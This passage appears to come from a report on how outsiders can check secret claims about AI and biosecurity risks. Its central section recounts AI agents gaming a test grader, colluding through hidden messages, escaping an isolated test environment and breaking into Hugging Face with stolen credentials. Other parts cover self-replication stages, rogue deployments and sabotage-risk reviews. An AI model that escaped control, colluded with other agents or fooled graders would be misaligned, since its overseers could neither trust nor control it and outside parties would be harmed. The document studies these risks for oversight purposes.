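To let people hold them to their claims about unfixed flaws, Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic commitments. A commitment fixes a claim now so that others can check it later. It works like this:

1. The researchers write a document that describes the flaw or the attack.
2. They run the document through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the document produces a completely different string.
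3. They publish the string, called a hash, and keep the document private. The hash for one unfixed flaw begins b63304b2 and is 56 characters long.
4. After the maintainer has had time to fix the flaw, they publish the document. Anthropic promised to do so no later than 135 days after reporting each flaw.
5. Anyone can then run the document through the same formula. If the result matches the published hash, the researchers had this exact document when they published the hash.

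The method depends on two properties of the formula. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the document, so attackers learn nothing useful. Nor can anyone feasibly produce two documents with the same hash, so the researchers can't swap in a better one later. (Carlini and colleagues name only the first property, pre-image resistance. Cryptographers call the second collision resistance, and a reader who distrusts the researchers needs it more.)

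A hash proves very little until the researchers publish the document behind it. As Carlini and colleagues point out, the document could be empty. A hash also contains no date. Anthropic's dashboard gives a "date committed" for each entry, but that date comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the date anyone computed or published the hash. A careful reader would want an independent copy of the page, such as one in a web archive.

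Anthropic's ledger also makes it harder to seal many claims and open only the successful ones. If the company withdraws a claim, its hash stays on the list with a mark beside it, so readers can count the claims Anthropic has dropped as well as those it has proved. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November.

This approach suits software because the document usually becomes safe to open eventually. A biologist who sealed a description of a weapon in 2026 could show in 2036 that she had been right, but only by publishing the description. If nobody has developed a defence by then, she can't safely open the file, and readers have only a hash that an empty document could have produced. A confidential reviewer could confirm that the file matched the hash, but readers would then have to trust the reviewer because they couldn't check the file themselves.

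A hash can leak a very short secret. If the sealed document contains only the name of a pathogen, an attacker can hash the name of every known pathogen and look for a match. Adding a long string of random characters to the document before hashing it prevents this. Still, a biologist who wants credit for foresight would do better to seal a forecast she can later reveal.

### Self-replication in stages

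Some dangers in computing have no single maintainer who could fix them, such as self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself onto new computers and keeps running without permission. METR introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023 and published a fuller threat model in November 2024, which Longterm Wiki keeps a copy of. In that threat model, agents escape their developer's control, acquire money and computing power, and multiply. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary, reports METR's view that the authorities probably could not shut down well-hidden groups of such agents. METR still gave testing specifically for this threat a lower priority than testing general abilities, such as adapting to new circumstances.

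RepliBench, a set of evaluations that the UK government's AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides self-replication into four stages: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of a secure system, getting the copy to run on other computers, and keeping it running there. Researchers can test each stage with dummy files and simulated services, then publish the scores without the successful attempts. The scores show which obstacles remain but give an attacker little help in getting past them.

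The institute later reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It ran the tests in a controlled setting and cautioned that models were unlikely to do as well in real conditions, where companies check who is renting their computers and staff look for intruders. An overall score can also hide a stage that a model always fails. A model that passed 80% of the tasks at three stages and none at the fourth would average 60% but could not replicate. Scores for each stage are therefore much more useful than the total and just as safe to publish.

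In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that an AI system built on a freely available model from Meta had copied itself in five out of ten trials, and one built on a freely available model from Alibaba had done so in nine out of ten. The researchers had told the systems to replicate and let them run commands on a computer that already held the model's files. The trials left out most of the difficulty in METR's threat model, because nobody was trying to stop the systems and they didn't have to pay for a new machine or stay hidden on it.

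Nobody needs to steal weights that anyone can download, which weakens the objection that the systems in the Fudan result never had to steal any. For models with downloadable weights, the second of the institute's four stages is already easy, and the open questions are whether a system could get money and computers and stay hidden. Cloud companies could make it harder to get money and computers by checking their customers' identities. Hiding is harder to prevent because no single organisation is responsible for finding a copy that has already escaped.

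### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave the public a real mechanism to examine, but only after the fact. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in earlier training runs had started leaving messages for one another in May on an internal service that supplied them with software. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in the test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the service. It shut down the affected copy, reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the service's software, and resumed its tests on 7 July.

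The next day, agents began using a different, previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of code. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had been the victim of an unknown AI attacker. OpenAI contacted it the following day as a worried customer. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its own agents had left behind, and Hugging Face recognised two of them from its investigation.

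OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July but said little about how the attack had worked. Three days later, when Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack. Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on 26 August, along with a 91-page investigation by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. By then OpenAI had reported the flaws to JFrog and helped to test the fixes, much as coordinated disclosure requires.

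The extra detail corrected the first account of why the agents attacked. In July, Fortune (2026) described agents looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents could already produce the answers. Many had impossible tasks, and they wrongly believed that an automated grader would check whether they had used the permitted method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues worked out the motive from roughly 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and readers could not have worked it out from the July announcements.

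They describe the weaknesses of their account at length. They had six days on site and far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and can't rule out that it misled them. Around 7% of the transcripts also contained commands that agents had faked, apparently as small experiments.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's report still omitted the exact prompt it had given the agents and contained no code, although Hugging Face had published some of its own. Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions in general terms. The agents were to use only one specified flaw in each target, and would fail if they did anything else. The full wording seems unlikely to have helped an attacker, and OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about it.

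Fixes don't remove every danger the reports reveal. JFrog can repair its software and Hugging Face can change its passwords, but everyone now knows that hundreds of agents can organise an attack by themselves, and OpenAI expects criminals to imitate them. This knowledge is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, but defenders should have it too, because they would otherwise plan for attackers with human limits on time and attention. Defenders also need tools. Platformer reports that Hugging Face could not defend itself with the leading American models, because their makers had restricted the models' help with cybersecurity, so it used Chinese ones.

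### Whether anyone changed their mind

Most well-known critics seem to have found support for what they already thought. Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said in an interview publicised by the AI Now Institute that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. She thinks that talk of machines with intentions helps OpenAI avoid blame and makes its products look powerful. Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, took some comfort that the system was trying to cheat on a test and not to take over the world. But he expected more such incidents and doubted that OpenAI's safeguards would reliably prevent them.

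Some people closer to the industry were more shaken. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes Roon, an OpenAI researcher with a large Twitter following, as seeming "spooked". The blog's author remembers when sceptics said that AI could only become dangerous if companies "magically" found billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which they later did by ordinary means. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also used ordinary means. They exploited software flaws and carelessly exposed passwords, as human hackers do, and needed no science that people couldn't understand afterwards.

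That removes one excuse for vagueness about the early stages of how an AI system might escape control, but not about the later ones. Of the four things RAND's team thought an AI would need to cause human extinction, the attack is relevant mainly to avoiding detection, since OpenAI took a week to notice what its agents had done. The agents weren't trying to harm anyone, and they depended entirely on computers that OpenAI was paying for and could switch off.

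Khlaaf has good evidence for the engineering failures. OpenAI ignored an early warning, gave its agents shared passwords and restarted the tests too soon. But nobody told the agents to work together or to attack another company, so better security would have contained their behaviour but would not explain it. Their training is probably part of the explanation. OpenAI says it trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. That may be enough to explain the behaviour, or the model may have acquired motives that nobody intended. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose. OpenAI also removed some details of how the model was trained and used from their report, citing intellectual property rather than the risk of helping an attacker.

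## Tiered disclosure and confidential expert review

Other confidential reviews use arrangements much like the one between OpenAI and the outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack. Someone outside the company sees evidence that the public can't, and the company has some say over what that person may examine or publish. Those terms, and what the company itself publishes, determine how much readers have to take on trust.

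### What the public should see

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, has proposed tiered disclosure, which gives audiences different amounts of detail according to their need and trustworthiness. Its *Issue Brief* on biological safety tests describes three tiers, based on preliminary thinking among member companies.

| Tier | Who gets the information | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
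| 1 | Everyone | The research question, general methods, participants' expertise, models tested, harmless sample tasks, main results and limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and how testers enhanced the model |
| 3 | People responsible for safeguards, such as the developer and sometimes the government | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private datasets |

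Critics such as Xing and Khlaaf are asking for much of what a fully specified threat model contains. Under this scheme, they would see one only if they were admitted to a trusted network, and the brief gives no criteria for admission. Even members of these networks would see little about the most serious threats, because those threat models should "remain mostly private".

The disclosure tier for many items can depend on the result. For example, a company would normally name the models it tested, but not if it had found a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Withholding the name is sensible in a single case, but if companies name their models whenever the result is good, attackers can infer from a missing name that the result was bad. A fixed delay for every result would avoid this. The brief suggests a delay only for specific weaknesses, which companies could share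 more widely after fixing them or after a set time, such as 12 months.

The Frontier Model Forum also reports that some experts think a company should disclose more when it claims its model lacks a dangerous ability. If the claim is true, the test results contain little that could help an attacker. But under this approach, sceptics get the least evidence when a company says its model has become dangerous. That matters if, as Ng suspects, companies use such warnings to persuade governments to block their competitors.

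In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a more demanding checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which are sets of test questions for AI models. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The criteria cover the threat a test is meant to help assess, how its designers built and marked it, how hard the testers tried to get good answers from the model, the model's scores, human scores for comparison, and the company's interpretation of the results.

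STREAM asks for a brief public threat model. The sample from McCaslin and colleagues describes a small group of attackers with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, for whom specialised laboratory work is a major barrier. Sceptics can dispute every part of this description without it teaching attackers anything. A company could publish a similar summary and keep the full threat model in the Frontier Model Forum's second tier.

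Two of the criteria address the complaint that warnings about AI are unfalsifiable. Companies should say which results would have changed their conclusion and predict how models will perform in the near future. In the sample report, the company states in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting, while a higher score would only call for more tests.

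If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the company may leave it out if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes that body's statement about it. Redaction can also be partial. One sample test question omits the pathogen and the method, but readers can still see that a good answer includes four protocol steps totaling about 600 words, and that the question is roughly average in difficulty.

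STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A company could meet every criterion with a bad test, provided it described the test honestly.

### Three reports against the standard

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. No report gave a sample question, full details of how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or a concrete result that would have overturned the company's conclusion.

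No single report came close to meeting all 16. For their best-documented tests, the Gemini report at least partly met five of 19 applicable criteria, the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the o3 report met 11 of 20, again counting criteria met in part.

Some of the missing facts were harmless to publish and changed what the scores meant. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on virology troubleshooting, but it used an easier form of the test, in which a model picks one correct answer, and both models may have reached its ceiling. On the version the test's designers recommend, which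 requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Reed and colleagues marked these reports against a standard they had helped to write, which gave them an interest in finding gaps. As precautions, two of them scored most of the tests separately, all three then discussed the differences, and each company had a chance to object. Their sample is small and dates from spring 2025, and they have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time.

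A company that follows STREAM decides what to withhold after it has run the test. RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, proposes assessing the risks of disclosure sooner. Under its *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), researchers look for information hazards before a project begins, within eight weeks of its start, and again at the end. They score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, and an independent review body advises on whether to publish, redact or stop. Earlier review would help with the problem the US biosecurity board faced in the bird flu case, when it received finished manuscripts. But the scheme relies heavily on researchers reporting their own hazards, and it has not been peer reviewed.

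### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Readers must rely on someone who has read a redacted passage to learn whether it hides something important. In October 2025, Anthropic had METR assess both the argument and the redactions in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In that report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the AI system itself that contribute to a later catastrophe.

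METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how a small team had access for about ten weeks to the unredacted report, an internal critique of it, sample data from Anthropic's tests and written answers to questions. METR found that the redactions were small and that the public version marked each one in place. They covered training methods, the filtering of training data, differences between models and the state of internal research. Anthropic cited misuse and commercial sensitivity, which METR thought were fair reasons on balance. METR said the only redactions that affected its own judgement concerned how much computing power had gone into Claude Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differed from it. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told the public what kind of information it had withheld there.

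The review also caught a mistake. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, because such pressure could teach a model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. This answer was confidential, so outside readers could not have questioned it. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic looked again, found that its answer might be wrong and revised parts of its report.

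METR checked other answers much less. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's official answers, but had interviewed only one by publication. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power. Its reviewers had to assume good faith on many points, and METR acknowledged that the process would not hold up against a developer who tried to game it.

Anthropic could also inspect the review before publication. METR says this was to prevent leaks of confidential information, and that Anthropic changed nothing. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three and nine. The list shrank partly because Anthropic fixed some of the issues, which is a good result, but someone who reads only the published review sees a stronger report than the one METR first received.

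METR (2026) reviews the original and revised versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 separately and lists the differences between them. METR did the same in May when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research (METR, 2026). For the Opus 4.6 review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that people without confidential access could also observe.

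In early 2026 METR negotiated better terms for a study of the AI systems that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), none of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR could therefore publish the uncomfortable finding that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, though not ones that would be hard to stop.

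The companies kept other kinds of influence. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without the public learning of it. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good working relationships influenced which redactions it challenged. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour is a reason to believe them, but its admissions also give some support to the suspicion that reviewers go easy on companies.

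### Testing Claude against nuclear secrets

The law restricts who may see evidence about nuclear weapons. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, began testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would give away dangerous information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment. The agency's specialists could compare Claude's answers with classified facts that Anthropic could not see. The public could see neither the answers nor the facts.

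After a year of tests, NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that it could share at a lower classification. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmful and harmless, and announced it in August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The two sides couldn't exchange secrets or users' conversations, so Anthropic wrote hundreds of artificial prompts, and NNSA confirmed that the classifier's labels for them were right. Anthropic reports that the classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly, catching 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagging none of the harmless ones.

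Those percentages are consistent only if nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, whereas hardly any real conversations are. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every harmful conversation it caught. A classifier with that 1% false alarm rate would have a 45% chance of raising no false alarms in a test with only 80 or so harmless prompts. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, and a second check then cleared them. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies publish false alarm rates for their biological safeguards, and the same figure would be useful for this classifier.

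Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, called the project "security theater", the AI Now Institute reports. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. A model could instead piece together something sensitive from public sources, and NNSA's year of testing may have shown whether Claude did. But Anthropic has published only the classifier's scores, not what NNSA found in Claude's answers, so readers can't tell whether Khlaaf is right. The people who know what NNSA found may not be allowed to disclose it.

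The arrangement also depends on the government and the company staying on good terms. On 27 February 2026, in a dispute over AI safeguards, the Trump administration ordered every US agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (AP, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). A week later, Salem (2026) noted in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the order might affect this work. No private reviewer could take over, because none has NNSA's access to classified information.

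### Lending out the data and hiding the answers

Outsiders can sometimes get the withheld data. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the screening software used by DNA suppliers often failed to recognise them. Before publishing, the team had told the software's makers, who improved their products, but the improved versions still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. The team kept the sensitive data out of the paper and gave it to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation that checks who is requesting the data and why.

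An approved applicant can test the claim without relying on a reviewer's word. When Rummel wanted the sequence of botulinum toxin H, he had to ask the scientist whose claim he hoped to check. A neutral body holding the data would have no discovery of its own to protect. It would still have to decide which applicants had good enough reasons for access, and a critic without a laboratory or an employer may find it hard to qualify.

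In 2023 the researcher Paul Bricman proposed another approach, in which specialists publish benchmark questions but hide the answers, giving only a hash of each one, much as Anthropic does for unfixed software flaws. A developer then hashes its model's answer with the same formula. A match shows that the model answered correctly, while a mismatch doesn't reveal the correct answer.

This works only for short, exact answers that are hard to guess. The questions may also point to something dangerous. And outsiders can't tell whether the specialists' answers are correct, so someone the outsiders trust would have to check the answers before the specialists sealed them.

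### An estimate that readers can take apart

Reviewers can also examine an argument that is already public. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimates how AI would change the risk that one person, or a very small group, engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. If AI let an extra 10% of science graduates make a fairly complex virus in a laboratory, and also helped them plan an attack, he estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90% range for the higher probability is wide, from 0.15% to 13%.

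The estimate comes from six figures that readers can change. For science graduates before AI, five of them work like this:

1. About 20 million people in the world have the education and the money.
2. About 1% of them could make the virus, which leaves 200,000.
3. About a third of those could carry out the rest of the plan, which leaves roughly 66,000.
4. About 0.03 in a million would try in a given year, which comes to 0.002 attempts.
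5. About 20% of attempts would start an epidemic, so the yearly chance is roughly 0.04%.

To account for AI, Righetti raises the second figure from 1% to 11% and doubles the fourth, because people may be more willing to try something that has become easier. The chance rises to about 0.9%. He puts the sixth figure, the number of deaths if an epidemic starts, at 2.5 million. A critic can say which of these figures is wrong. Righetti's summary table describes the third figure as the share who would be caught, but his survey treats it as the share who succeed.

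Six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, reviewed the model in spring 2025. Righetti chose specialists whose published views differed, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the forecasters, whose opinions he did not know. The specialists received $1,000 each and the forecasters $400, for about five hours' work. The reviewers gave their own estimates for every step, saw a summary of one another's reasons and could then revise. Their median estimate for the yearly chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to Righetti's own estimate.

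That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered. The reviewers also disagreed more than the medians suggest, and on several steps one reviewer's entire range lay above another's. He published the reviewers' names but kept their answers anonymous, so readers know that people with differing views took part but not which of them found the risk plausible.

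Righetti offers a way to work out how much a trial's result would matter. The review didn't need anyone to reveal an attack method, but it also didn't establish that AI gives graduates this much help. The 2025 laboratory trial found no clear increase for novices.

### What the law and the companies now promise

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, but some rules on redaction now have legal force. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and reports on their new models. Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The description helps readers tell whether a developer removed information for commercial or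 safety reasons. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also lets developers publish redacted documents.

Neither law entitles a critic to read the missing passages. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028, which should at least let someone outside the company see more of the evidence. How much the public gains will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and disclose.

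In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could do much of what METR couldn't in 2025, such as talking to many employees, but they would also depend on the company every day. The pledge will be worth more if the evaluators can publish without the company's approval and the company can't end the arrangement without disclosing it.

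### A mixed panel, stage by stage

None of these reviews was set up to settle a dispute over a claim whose evidence is kept secret. Suppose a specialist says that a new AI model would help a science graduate past the hardest laboratory stage of making a dangerous virus. She has transcripts but won't publish them. A critic replies that the work depends on manual skill, which no chatbot can supply. They could take the dispute to a panel.

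1. They agree on a question and publish it before anyone sees the transcripts. It might be whether the model would raise the share of graduates who get past this stage by at least 10 percentage points, compared with the internet alone. Each also says what result would count against them.
2. The specialist nominates three panellists and the critic nominates three. A public body that neither side pays provides a chair and a secure room. Every panellist declares their funding, and each side may reject one of the other's choices.
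3. All six read a summary without the hazardous details. One panellist from each side also reads the full transcripts in the secure room, takes no copies, and answers the others' questions as far as is safe.
4. Each panellist privately writes down a probability and the reasons for it. The chair circulates these without names, the panel discusses them, and everyone gives a second estimate.
5. The panel commissions a trial in which beginners attempt a harmless task that needs the same skill, with and without the model.
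6. The specialist may ask the chair to remove hazardous details from the findings. Nobody may remove the estimates, the trial results or a dissent.
7. The model's developer gets time to block the dangerous answers, and the panel then publishes on a date fixed at the start, whatever it has found.

With invented results, the published finding might read like this:

> The specialist's nominees lowered their probability estimates from 60–80% to 45–70%, and the critic's nominees raised theirs from 5–20% to 10–35%. All six accept that the model gave correct advice about a real obstacle, but they disagree about whether a graduate could carry it out by hand. In the harmless trial, 9 of 40 people with the model succeeded, compared with 5 of 40 without it, a gap that chance could easily produce. We removed two passages because they could help an attacker. The critic's nominee who read them agrees that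 they do not alter this finding.

The panel has narrowed the question without settling it. Its review rules out both the critic's claim that the specialist has no evidence and her claim that the transcripts prove her case. Both can now ask for a larger trial of manual skill, which would be safe to publish in full.

### How the panel could fail

Reviewers may be lenient with people they depend on, as METR's account suggests. The critic's nominees have no such relationship to protect, although some may have built their careers on skepticism and be just as reluctant to change their minds. The fixed publication date stops either side from quietly withdrawing once it starts to lose. An AI company could still refuse to supply its model, in which case the chair should report the refusal.

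A larger panel is also more likely to leak. If each reader of the transcripts has a 1% chance of revealing them, the risk of a leak is about 2% with two readers, 6% with six and 26% with thirty, so only two panellists read everything. The critic's side then depends on one person's judgement, so the critic should choose a specialist in the disputed stage over a well-known sceptic.

The finding can be hazardous because it tells readers that six experts confirmed a chatbot's advice about a real obstacle. The delay in the last stage handles this better than publishing only the panel's rejections, because people would soon learn to read silence as confirmation. But the delay works only while the developer controls the model. If anyone can download the model, nobody can block its answers, and the panel may have to publish only the estimates and leave out what the six experts agreed on.

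The experts may also still disagree after their review, as the US biosecurity board did over Fouchier's bird flu paper. A panel that reported only a vote or an average would hide what its members disagreed about, which is the most useful part of its work. If the two sides agree about the laboratory work but disagree about how many people would ever attempt such an attack, a government learns that it should ask criminologists as well as virologists.

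Readers still have to trust that a reviewer nominated by the critics read the passages and reported on them honestly, but they no longer have to trust the specialist or a reviewer the specialist chose. A reader who initially thought the mechanism very unlikely may reasonably still doubt it after a panel confirms it. Thorstad was willing to accept the word of outside bodies even though he had not picked them for sharing his doubts. No confidential arrangement will satisfy a critic who wouldn't believe even his own nominee, so he can only ask for publication.
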